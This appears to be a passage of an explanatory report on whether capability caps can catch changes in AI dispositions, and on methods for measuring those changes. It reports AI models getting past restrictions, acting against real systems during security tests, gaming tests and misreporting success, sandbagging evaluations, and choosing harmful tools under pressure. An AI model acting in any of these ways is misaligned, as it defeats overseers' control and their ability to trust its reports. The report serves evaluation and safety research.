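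A supporter can also point out that a ban on growth doesn't have to replace every other safety rule. Consumer and discrimination law can deal with misleading sales assistants and unfair recruitment agents. Extra conditions would also make a treaty harder to agree and enforce. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty for governments that don't trust each other, and they think verification is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Inspectors from the United States and China could count those chips without first agreeing on how an AI system should behave.

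### What METR's reviewers concluded

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's conclusion that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

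The review was relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

This should encourage supporters of capability limits. The reviewers assessed catastrophic risk without having to settle what the models were inclined to do. If everyone had frozen capabilities in July 2026, the main reason for thinking the risk low would still have held even as the models' dispositions drifted.

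But a model with limited capability may still sometimes succeed at causing serious harm, so it matters how often it tries. Suppose a model's attempts at some catastrophic act succeed one time in a thousand, and it makes an attempt at one in every million opportunities. Expected harm is then very low. If drift raised the rate of attempts to one in a thousand opportunities, expected harm would be a thousand times higher, even though the model was no more capable. METR's finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments in early 2026 suggests that the chance of success was already above zero for some of the steps towards serious harm.

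The margin may also have been shrinking. In its spring assessment, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It later had much more access to Anthropic's non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A freeze in July would have held capabilities at a level METR considered low-risk, but a freeze a year later might hold them at a dangerous level.

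### Where the limit sits

A capability cap can limit a harm only if it is set below the skill that harm requires. If the system is already above that level when it is capped, how often it causes harm depends on its disposition and the safeguards around it.

Such a freeze could leave in place behaviour like that seen when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5. In a security exercise, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately on, and the safeguards in Anthropic's generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

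The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model attacked as often as before. When the institute asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, so ignorance of the harm doesn't explain what it did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames this incident and three others on poor operational security and on the company's models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

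Nobody compared an earlier and a later version of Mythos 5 in those 43 runs, so they aren't evidence of drift. But suppose a company adapted such a model and the share of runs with unsanctioned actions doubled, while its capability scores stayed the same. A limit on capability growth would accept the new version. A model's behavior could equally improve. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

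It is hard to deliberately set a cap below the dangerous level. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces particularly dangerous capabilities, so they choose a cautious figure. Their proposed treaty would ban new training runs starting at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used for DeepSeek-R1 or 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Existing models above that threshold would stay in use, so for them the treaty works more like a freeze. Scher and colleagues also expect better algorithms and data to make models more capable, perhaps much more, for the same amount of computation. Capability can therefore rise over time under a fixed limit on computation, which is one reason they would restrict research too.

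A growth limit that compares each version only with the one before it can miss large cumulative gains. If each monthly update may gain up to 2 points, a system can gain 24 points in a year without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the original reference version avoids this.

People can also increase the harm a system could do without making it more skilled. A model that drafts payment instructions for an accountant to approve has little opportunity to steal. If the company lets the same model send payments, n and h in the formula both rise, but the model's score on a test of accounting questions stays the same. A developer who argues that a system is safe because it is unable to do serious harm therefore has to reconsider that argument whenever someone gives the system new access.

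### Smaller harms that happen often

A capability cap that prevents every catastrophe may still allow a lot of ordinary harm. The hypothetical office agent, which handles 200,000 tasks a week, went from 40 unauthorised risky actions a week to 800. If each one costs the company $100 to fix, the weekly cost rises from $4,000 to $80,000, or about $4 million more a year. This is not a threat to humanity, and an international inspectorate has no reason to address it, but the company and its customers do.

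Lowering the cap wouldn't prevent harmful acts that take no more skill than useful ones. An agent that can tidy a folder can delete the wrong file, and a sales assistant that can explain a warranty can misdescribe it. Any cap low enough to prevent these harms would also make the system useless. Catastrophic acts usually take more skill. Seizing control of a data centre and holding it against its owners, for example, takes far more skill than most office work, so a cap could prevent the seizure and still allow the office work.

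For the most capable agents, there may be no gap between the skill their work requires and the skill sabotage requires. An agent that helps develop new models needs to understand in detail how they learn and how researchers test them, and it could use that understanding to spoil a safety test. A cap low enough to prevent sabotage might also keep the agent from doing its job. Few agents are in this position, but AI companies increasingly place their models in it.

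When an update changes the disposition of a model with many millions of users, it also reaches them all at about the same time, so small harms to individuals can become large in total. For example, the sycophantic GPT-4o update encouraged impulsive decisions, and even a slight effect on each person could add up. A capability limit wouldn't detect the total harm, because it measures the skill of one system rather than the combined effects of its copies.

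### Can skill and disposition be separated?

So far the argument has treated s and p as independent, but a change in disposition can also change a system's test scores. Persistence is the clearest example. If a model has probability q of solving a problem on each attempt and makes k independent attempts, it succeeds with probability

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 5%, a model that gives up after one attempt succeeds 5% of the time, while a model that tries 20 times succeeds 64% of the time, even though both are equally good on each attempt. A capability test with no time limit would record a large gain, and a growth limit would stop the persistent version. The same formula applies to a model's attempts to get past a restriction. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

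OpenAI met this problem with a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, then paused access after the model behaved in ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed. Earlier models generally stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past. In one case, OpenAI had told it to share its results only within the company, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to publish them. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and took about an hour to get past the restrictions that blocked it. In another case, each of its steps could look acceptable on its own, but together they led to an outcome that OpenAI would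 not have approved.

The case doesn't meet the standard for a blind spot in a capability limit, because the model was more capable than its predecessors and a limit on capability growth might well have stopped it. It does show that short tasks can miss the effects of persistence, since a model has little chance to persist in a test that ends after a few minutes.

OpenAI's account also leaves it unclear how much the disposition had changed. It says in one place that previous models would simply stop and return to the user, and in another that they failed to find a weakness and gave up. If they stopped without looking, the new model behaved differently because its disposition was different. If they looked and failed, the disposition was already there, and the new model was persistent enough to act on it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on the account, takes the second view. He argues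 that a model which searches for a way out isn't safe merely because it fails to find one, and that developers should expect a more capable model to succeed. On his reading, the earlier models' limited ability had been protecting OpenAI from an inclination that its tests hadn't revealed.

One of OpenAI's fixes makes capability and disposition even harder to separate. The company found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. When it trained the new model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer. Some of what looked like disobedience may therefore have been forgetting, in which case improving a skill also improved the model's behavior. A strict limit on capability growth could rule out this kind of fix if the training also raised the model's capability scores.

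Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the main problem, and OpenAI's own evidence partly supports him. In one incident, the model openly told its user that it was working around a control, and its written reasoning gave the same account, so it hadn't forgotten the control existed. He also objects that monitoring catches bad attempts without removing whatever leads the model to make them. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, its new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. This result measures the safeguards more than the model. But OpenAI also reports that when its models improved on tests built from real incidents, they behaved more safely in actual use, which suggests that their conduct had improved to some extent.

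Willingness to take risks can look like skill for a simpler reason, which is that it can save time. Suppose an agent has 30 minutes to complete as many tasks as possible, each task takes five minutes, and asking for permission adds three minutes per task. An agent that always asks finishes three tasks, and one that never asks finishes six. Without the time limit, both would finish everything and get the same score.

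Refusals affect scores too. A model that refuses 30% of the questions on a test of dangerous chemical knowledge and answers 80% of the others correctly scores 56%. If an adaptation cuts its refusals to 5% and leaves its accuracy on the rest at 80%, its score rises to 76%, although it has learned no chemistry. A growth limit would rightly stop this version, because the model has become more dangerous to release. The coding agent that became less likely to refuse after accumulating memories of ordinary software work might also have exceeded such a limit, but a limit based on ordinary programming tasks might have missed the change.

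So a capability test sometimes detects a change in disposition, but less often as testers get better at measuring capability. To find out what a system can do when it is trying, they will remove the refusals, allow plenty of time and give every version the same number of attempts. In the chemistry example, both versions would then score 80%, and the limit would accept the one that refuses less. A cruder test would have caught the change, but developers shouldn't rely on crude tests, because a higher score doesn't show whether the model has become more knowledgeable, more persistent or more willing to help with something harmful.

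A change in disposition could also make a model deliberately underperform in tests. Testers would then underestimate its skill, and the limit would let through a system it was meant to stop. Further training on the test tasks may recover the hidden skill, but testers would first have to suspect that it exists. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists two limitations of its own argument: its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. The case for ignoring disposition therefore rests on at least one assumption about disposition, that the model is really trying during tests.

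### When a limit is enough

Whether a capability limit is enough depends on the harm. For a particular catastrophe, it is enough if testers can set an upper bound on the relevant skills that is well below what the catastrophe would require. The bound has to account for the system's tools and access and for the number of copies that could work together. Testers also have to compare later versions with the original. A small translation model with no tools could meet these conditions for the risk of a rogue deployment. It would then be unable to start one even if its values changed a great deal.

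A capability cap offers partial protection when a model that attempted serious harm might succeed but probably wouldn't. METR's reviewers put the July 2026 models in roughly this position. A cap would keep the chance of success from growing and give researchers time to improve safeguards and alignment. But any increase in the model's inclination to try would still add to the risk, so the developer would need some way to detect it.

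A capability cap doesn't protect against harmful drift when the system can already do the harm. This is usually true of everyday damage by office agents and sales assistants, and it would also be true if governments froze capability after models had become dangerous. To find out whether an update has made such a system more likely to do harm, its developer has to test what the system tends to do.

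## How can a disposition be measured?

Tests of skill rest on a convenient assumption, which is that more skill never lowers the chance of success. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to score exams, puts this assumption into a formula. Each question has a difficulty b, each test-taker has an ability θ on the same scale, and the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

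Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the parameter a sets its steepness. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and any extra ability raises the chance of success.

The formula doesn't suit caution, because an agent can have too much of it. An office agent with too little caution deletes files that people still need, while one with far too much asks for permission before opening a folder. If θ stood for caution, the formula would rate the second agent above any sensible one, and an agent too cautious to do anything would get the highest rating.

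### An acceptable range for each question

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replace the single difficulty with two limits, bₗ and bᵤ. A model is likely to succeed on a question if its position θ lies between them. Their formula multiplies a curve that rises at the lower limit by one that falls at the upper limit:

P = σ(a′(θ − bₗ)) · σ(a′(bᵤ − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

The half-width of the range is r = (bᵤ − bₗ)/2, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 makes the edges steeper when the range is narrow. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes P equal 1 at the midpoint, and P is close to 0.5 at either limit. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the ordinary one for skill.

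The formula includes the division because a narrow range doesn't make a question hard for every model. Suppose a model that likes red must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A model that prefers blue should get both questions right, so the formula has to allow a probability of 1 for each.

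The choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% and $500 with a probability of 1% has limits of −3 and 1, on a scale where positive numbers mean aversion to risk. With a = 1, the half-width is 2, a′ is about 1.65 and σ(a′r)² is about 0.93. A model at θ = 0 then succeeds with probability

P = σ(1.65 × 3) × σ(1.65 × 1) / 0.93 ≈ 0.90

A much more timid model, at θ = 2, succeeds only 17% of the time.

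Suppose an update moves the first model from 0 to −2, which makes it much more willing to gamble. Its chance of success on this question is still 90%, because both positions are one step from the midpoint of −1. A test made up of such questions would miss the change. But on a question with limits of −1 and 3, its chance of success would fall from 90% to 17%.

For this reason, testers ask many questions with different limits and look for the θ that makes the pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. The probability that a model passes the first question and fails the second is about 0.09 at θ = 0 and 0.74 at θ = −2. That result is about eight times as probable at θ = −2, but two answers are too few to rely on.

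Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 estimate the limits of the range for every question, using a written rubric that describes each level from −3 to 3. They tried the method on four dispositions: a preference for red over blue, aversion to risk, extraversion, and a tendency to answer without knowing enough. Each had about 250 questions. They then instructed twelve models to show each disposition more or less strongly. In most cases the estimated position followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more, but there were exceptions, such as GPT-4o on extraversion, at 0.60.

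One estimate failed when the researchers told OpenAI's o1 to be extremely reluctant to answer. The method placed the model at −13.7, give or take 393, presumably because its answers fit any position beyond the end of the scale about equally well. A developer who recorded only the −13.7 might think the model had changed enormously, so an estimated position needs an error range.

### How much dispositions improve predictions

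Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether dispositions help to predict a model's results, using 360 questions that each came with a passage. Half of the questions could be answered from the passage. For the rest, the correct response was to say that the passage didn't contain the answer, which takes restraint as well as reading skill. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a particular model would get each question right, based on ratings of what the question demanded. They scored the classifier by the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

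With ratings for 18 capabilities, the classifier scored between 0.67 and 0.69 on average, depending on how the researchers had instructed the models. Adding a rating for the tendency to answer without knowing enough raised the average by slightly less than 0.02. The gain was larger for some models, such as Gemma 3 instructed to overreach, for which the score rose from 0.815 to 0.864. But for one small Qwen model instructed to hold back, adding ratings for all four dispositions lowered the score from 0.629 to 0.586.

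The researchers repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks, including questions from law school and civil service exams. When the classifier had to predict results on a benchmark it hadn't seen in training, disposition ratings added 0.019 and helped for 10 of 12 models. When it had seen questions from the same benchmark, they added 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from zero.

These gains are small. Exam questions leave little room for a disposition to show, so a developer shouldn't expect to find drift by examining ordinary benchmark results more closely. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect dispositions to matter more for agents, in long tasks and in social settings, but they leave that for future work.

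*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released in October 2026 by several of the same researchers, extends the method to 28 dispositions, including altruism, conformity, the need for power and Machiavellianism. The battery has 8,376 questions, about 300 per disposition, set in high-risk contexts such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Each question is meant to distinguish between models at two neighbouring levels of a disposition, such as −2 and the next more extreme level.

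GPT-4o wrote the questions, and GPT-5.1 judged the acceptable range for each without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%. One level is a large error on a seven-level scale. Such errors matter less for detecting drift than for placing a single model on the scale, because a badly labelled question affects the estimates for both versions of the model. The battery includes the questions and their ranges, but no estimates for AI systems.

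### Tempting an agent with a harmful tool

Answering multiple-choice questions about gambles is very different from acting as an agent with access to a company's servers. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested what models do when they have tools. Each scenario gave an agent a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful, and the instructions described the damage the harmful one would do. All the tools were simulated, so a model needed no real skill in hacking or biology to choose the harmful one, and using it harmed nobody.

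The researchers wrote 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks, and self-proliferation, in which an AI system copies or modifies itself without human oversight. They ran each scenario under each of six kinds of pressure, making 5,874 tasks. The pressure came from deadlines, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent's survival, the prospect of more power, or cues about whether anyone was evaluating it. Meanwhile, the safe tool kept returning error messages indicating that the fault lay in the system behind it, not with the agent.

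Models chose the harmful tool much more often under pressure, and more often still as the pressure grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible, choosing it in 79.0% of cases under pressure, and OpenAI's o3 was the least susceptible. Tool names affected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini the most. When the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless names, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. In one scenario, they renamed "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode" without changing what the tool did or the warning about its consequences.

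The companies have since replaced all four models with newer ones, so the rates do not show how current products behave. They also do not show how often agents do harm in everyday use. The safe tool never worked, so an agent had to either fail at its task or do harm, and few agents face that choice often.

The effect of names is more directly relevant to adaptation, because renaming an agent's tools is an edit to its scaffold. This edit would barely raise the agent's score on a test of skill. If it made the agent more willing to use a dangerous tool, a growth limit would probably still allow the new version. To confirm that the limit had missed such a change, someone would have to measure the agent's skill with both sets of names.

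Sehwag and colleagues also found that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to how often it chose the harmful tool. A developer therefore can't infer a model's disposition from its capability ranking. But they compared different models, so the finding doesn't show how much a single model's disposition changes while its capability stays the same.

### Comparing two versions

To find drift, testers need results for both the reference version and the changed one, from the same test. A paired comparison goes as follows:

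1. Choose a set of n prompts, and decide what counts as harmful before seeing any responses.
2. Give every prompt to both versions several times, with the settings they have in real use, because a model's responses vary from one run to the next.
3. For each prompt, work out the share of harmful responses from each version, and subtract the old share from the new one.
4. Average these n differences, and work out how far the average could be off by chance.

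If n differences have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average is s/√n, and the usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of that average.

Suppose the company with the sales assistant puts the same 400 customer questions to each version and collects ten replies to each question. The old version misleads the customer in 3.0% of replies and the new one in 4.5%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If the differences for individual questions have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 10/√400 = 0.5 points. Two standard errors either side of the difference give a range of 0.5 to 2.5 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

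It matters that both versions answered the same questions. Some questions tempt any sales assistant to mislead, such as one about a competitor's cheaper product, and others hardly ever do. Suppose the company had given each version its own random set of 400 questions, and the rates varied between questions with standard deviations of 12 points for the old version and 15 for the new one. The standard error would then be

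√(12²/400 + 15²/400) ≈ 0.96 points

and the range would run from −0.4 to 3.4 points. The same average rise would no longer be clear evidence of drift.

A test of skill needs the same treatment. If the new version's score has risen by 0.2 points, with a range from −0.9 to 1.3, the company could say with some confidence that the rise was within a 2-point limit, and it would have found a blind spot in that limit. With a range from −2.6 to 3.0, it couldn't tell whether the limit had held.

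When an adaptation changes more than the model's weights, testers can swap the parts one at a time. Suppose an agent receives new weights and a tool for deleting files in the same month, and it begins to delete files without asking. Testers could give the tool to the agent with its old weights. If it deletes files without asking just as often, the tool explains the rise, and the new weights haven't made the agent more willing to act without permission. If it does so less often, the new weights contributed.

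To make such comparisons, the developer has to keep the reference version in working order, with its prompts, memory and tools as well as its weights. An outside tester who can reach a model only through the developer's servers can no longer compare the two versions once the developer retires the old one.

### Fixed tests and monitoring

In *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, OpenAI lists three ways of observing behaviour besides its fixed tests and adversarial audits: monitoring training, monitoring internal use, and simulating deployment.

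Fixed tests suit the paired comparison best because their prompts stay the same. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes how Meta tested both skill and disposition before releasing a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Meta compared the model with three others whose weights were already public. For the disposition tests, it calculated 95% ranges by bootstrapping, or drawing many random samples from the results and measuring how much the average varies.

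On a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, Meta's model scored 63.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 61.4%, each give or take about 2 points. On a separate test of 40 hacking challenges, they solved 10 and 11. Yet gpt-oss-120b showed undesirable dispositions substantially less often. This difference isn't drift, because these are separate models, but a developer could run the same kind of tests on two versions of one model.

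Fixed tests require someone to think of the behaviour first. For example, a paired comparison on OpenAI's release tests would have missed the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update. Monitoring is more likely to find behaviour that nobody predicted. During limited internal use, OpenAI discovered how its long-running model got past restrictions, then built new tests from what it had seen.

During training, developers can compare successive checkpoints, as Højmark and colleagues did for reward-seeking, and notice a disposition while it is still spreading. After deployment, comparing two versions of a model is harder because people may use them differently. Suppose a company's office agent acts without permission in 0.1% of scheduling tasks and 1% of file clean-ups. If a tenth of its work is clean-ups, the overall rate is 0.19%. If that share grows to 40%, the overall rate rises to 0.46%, even though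 the agent's behavior on each kind of task hasn't changed. The company would have to compare the rates for each kind of task separately, and even those could change if this month's clean-ups were harder than last month's.

Some monitoring is possible from outside. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from a public dataset and from the traffic of her own research group, Transluce. Around 2% of sessions included severe cases of evading oversight, and around 2% included severe cases of overstating success. One agent deleted a failing test that it was supposed to convert, then reported the tests as converted. Repeating the survey a year later could show whether such behaviour had become more common, but both the agents and their tasks would have changed.

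### Replaying real conversations

Simulated deployment uses realistic conversations, as monitoring does, but keeps the prompts constant, as a fixed test does. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that people had with an earlier OpenAI model and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off before one of the old model's responses and have the new model write that response instead. Automated graders then check the new responses for undesirable behaviour. Models seem unable to tell these conversations from real use, whereas they easily recognise many fixed tests.

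OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports results from about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company registered its predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in advance and later compared them with what happened. It made predictions for other models in the GPT-5 series retrospectively. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurred in 10 of every 100,000 responses, a typical estimate would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

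When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, simulation predicted the direction and the new rate better than either the set of difficult prompts OpenAI uses for launch decisions or the assumption that the old rate would continue. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time.

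An automated search through the simulated responses would also have revealed, before release, a behaviour that nobody had listed. GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a web search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. It was the only new kind of misalignment that the company found in the ChatGPT traffic it analysed.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. For the hypothetical office agent, which does 200,000 tasks a week, that limit is about one incident a week if each task counts as one message. The method could easily measure the agent's rise from 0.02% to 0.4%, and a twentyfold increase would be hard to mistake for an error of the usual size.

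To use the method for a paired comparison, a developer would have both versions continue the same conversations. The developer could also estimate the method's error by having the reference version replay its own conversations. Any difference from the original responses, beyond chance, must come from the simulation. When OpenAI did this, it found that much of the error, and especially the largest mistakes, came from imperfect imitation of the real setting. Changes in what users ask were a smaller problem, and using recent conversations seemed to reduce it.

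Agents are harder to simulate, because an agent's next step may depend on hundreds of earlier tool calls, and repeating them on live systems could do damage. OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools, and gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some sources. A separate model then tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones. The simulation passed as real 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% of the time with the extra material, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

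OpenAI then replayed 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used GPT-5.4 as a coding agent. When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions, the rates of misaligned behaviour were just about within the error bars of the real ones. When GPT-5.5 continued the same sessions, it was more misaligned in most categories. This is close to the comparison needed to check for drift. It doesn't show that a capability limit would miss drift, though, because GPT-5.5 was a new model, and a limit might have blocked it for being more capable.

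The simulation covers only one response at a time, so it could miss a disposition that appears only late in a long session. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those experiments were preliminary. Some of the graders also depend on the model's written reasoning, so they would fail if a model learned to leave its intentions out. If an agent has changed through its memory, the developer has to restore the right memory for each version before the replay. Otherwise, the versions will behave alike even though the agent has changed.

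Outsiders rarely have access to a company's conversations, so OpenAI tried using 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection, to estimate how often behaviours occur. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data, and were often within a factor of three of the real rates. Choosing the better of two models from the WildChat estimates was also more accurate than chance. An outside auditor could therefore detect a large change in a common behaviour, but would probably miss a rise of 50%.

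### Automated auditing

Some harmful behaviour is too rare to turn up in a sample of ordinary conversations, so auditors try to elicit it by inventing situations, pushing the model and changing their approach when it doesn't react. Anthropic has automated much of this work with Petri, a tool it made freely available in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "Find out whether the model will hide a mistake from its employer." One AI model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates any tools, while the target model responds. A third model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception or flattery.

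Two versions of a model are harder to compare when the auditor adapts its questions to their answers. If the changed version gives a slightly different first answer, the auditor asks a different second question, and after ten turns the two conversations have little in common. The developer can still start both versions from the same instructions, run each instruction many times with the same auditor and judge, and compare the average scores. This pairs the scores by instruction rather than by identical conversation, so the differences vary more and the error range is wider.

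Replaying conversations in which the changed version misbehaved, this time with the reference version, can show that a particular failure is new. But it exaggerates the overall difference, because the auditor chose those conversations for their effect on only one version. Das and colleagues' search for tests that only their changed assistants failed had the same drawback. A fairer procedure gives the auditor the same number of attempts to elicit misbehavior from each version, then replays every conversation that succeeded with both.

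Auditors could do more with access to the model's internals. For example, they could use persona vectors to check whether an update had shifted its activations towards a trait. Outsiders need the developer's permission for this access and for internal test results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff work at OpenAI's offices and examine how well the company's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire as participants in the same programme.

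| Method | What it can detect | Main cost | Could an outside party run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with acceptable ranges | A shift in either direction on a named scale, such as aversion to risk | Experts' time to write the rubrics, then little per test | Yes, with access to both versions |
| Simulated harmful tools | Greater willingness to do harm under pressure | Thousands of scenarios to write and check, and many agent runs | Yes, since the code for PropensityBench is public |
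| Other fixed tests | Changes in behaviour that someone has already thought of | A new test for each new behaviour | Yes, if the developer shares the tests or others exist |
| Monitoring of real use | Unexpected behaviour and its actual frequency | Constant review of private data, and some harm may come first | Only with access to logs, or on public datasets |
| Simulated deployment | Changes in behaviour that occurs more than about once in 200,000 messages | A realistic copy of the product's setting, then computation | Yes, less accurately, with public conversations |
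| Automated auditing | Rare or severe behaviour that a determined search can provoke, but not its everyday rate | Computation for the auditor, target and judge, and people to check the findings | Yes, though access to the model's internals depends on the developer |

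## How far can measurements of disposition be trusted?

When it released Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model's behaviour in tests was "roughly comparable" to that of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. The UK AI Security Institute later put both through the same 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8%. These comparisons could both be right, because testers measure what a model tends to do in the situations they chose, and the same two models can compare very differently in other situations.

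Comparing two versions of a system on the same prompts doesn't remove this problem, because both versions could behave well on those prompts and differ elsewhere. The comparison can also go wrong on the prompts it covers, because the behaviour may be too rare to show up, the model may recognise the test, the judge may misread the answers, or the developer may have trained the model on similar cases.

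### How many runs does a rare behaviour need?

Suppose testers run an agent n times and see no harmful action. If the runs are independent and the true rate of harmful actions is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 30,000 clean runs, the bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. The hypothetical office agent handles 200,000 tasks a week, so a rate just inside that bound would still mean about 20 harmful actions a week. Lowering the bound to one harmful action a week would take 600,000 clean runs, as many tasks as the agent handles in three weeks.

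To find drift, testers have to tell two rates apart. They usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of noticing a real change (the power). These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. If the old rate is p₁ and the new one p₂, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

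runs. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, that is 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 runs per version.

| Change in the rate of harmful actions | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| From 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| From 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 |
| From 0.02% to 0.4%, as in the office agent | 2,300 |

If a behaviour is ten times rarer, it takes ten times as many runs to detect that its rate has doubled. A twentyfold rise, like the office agent's, is much easier to detect.

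Real tests usually fall short of these figures because their runs aren't independent. Testers often repeat a prompt many times, and a model that behaves well on the first attempt will probably do so on the others. If each prompt gets m runs, statisticians divide the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to estimate how many independent runs they are worth. ρ is 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and 1 if the prompt alone decides the outcome. Suppose the 30,000 clean runs came from 300 prompts with 100 runs each, and ρ is 0.2. The divisor is 20.8, so the runs are worth about 1,440 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 480. If ρ were 1, the bound would be 1 in 100. Prompts that closely resemble one another weaken the evidence in the same way. When comparing two versions, however, giving both the same prompts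 removes some of this variation.

Checking many traits creates false alarms. If a developer tests 100 unchanged traits at the 5% level after each update, about five will appear to have changed. With monthly updates, that is about 60 false alarms a year. The developer could require much stronger evidence for each trait, so that the chance of any false alarm stays around 5%, but distinguishing a 0.1% rate from a 0.2% rate would then take about 56,000 runs per version. Repeating only the tests that raised an alarm, with new prompts, takes fewer runs. At most about one false alarm in 20 would recur. This approach would also miss some real changes. If each round has an 80% chance of detecting a change, both rounds will detect it only 64% of the time.

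### What monitoring adds

Monitoring covers far more behaviour than any test. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes 24 hours of testing that the company required before staff could use the model in its agentic tools. A team ran about a dozen kinds of assessment in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. But Anthropic saw the most concerning behaviours only later, when it monitored internal use of the model.

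Searching on this scale can still miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests, which found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including logs from training and from other tests, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

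Monitoring found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no opportunity to misbehave in the same way. The rate of one incident per 120 million runs therefore doesn't show how often the models were inclined to misbehave. To measure that, a developer also has to count the occasions on which the harmful act was possible.

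### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

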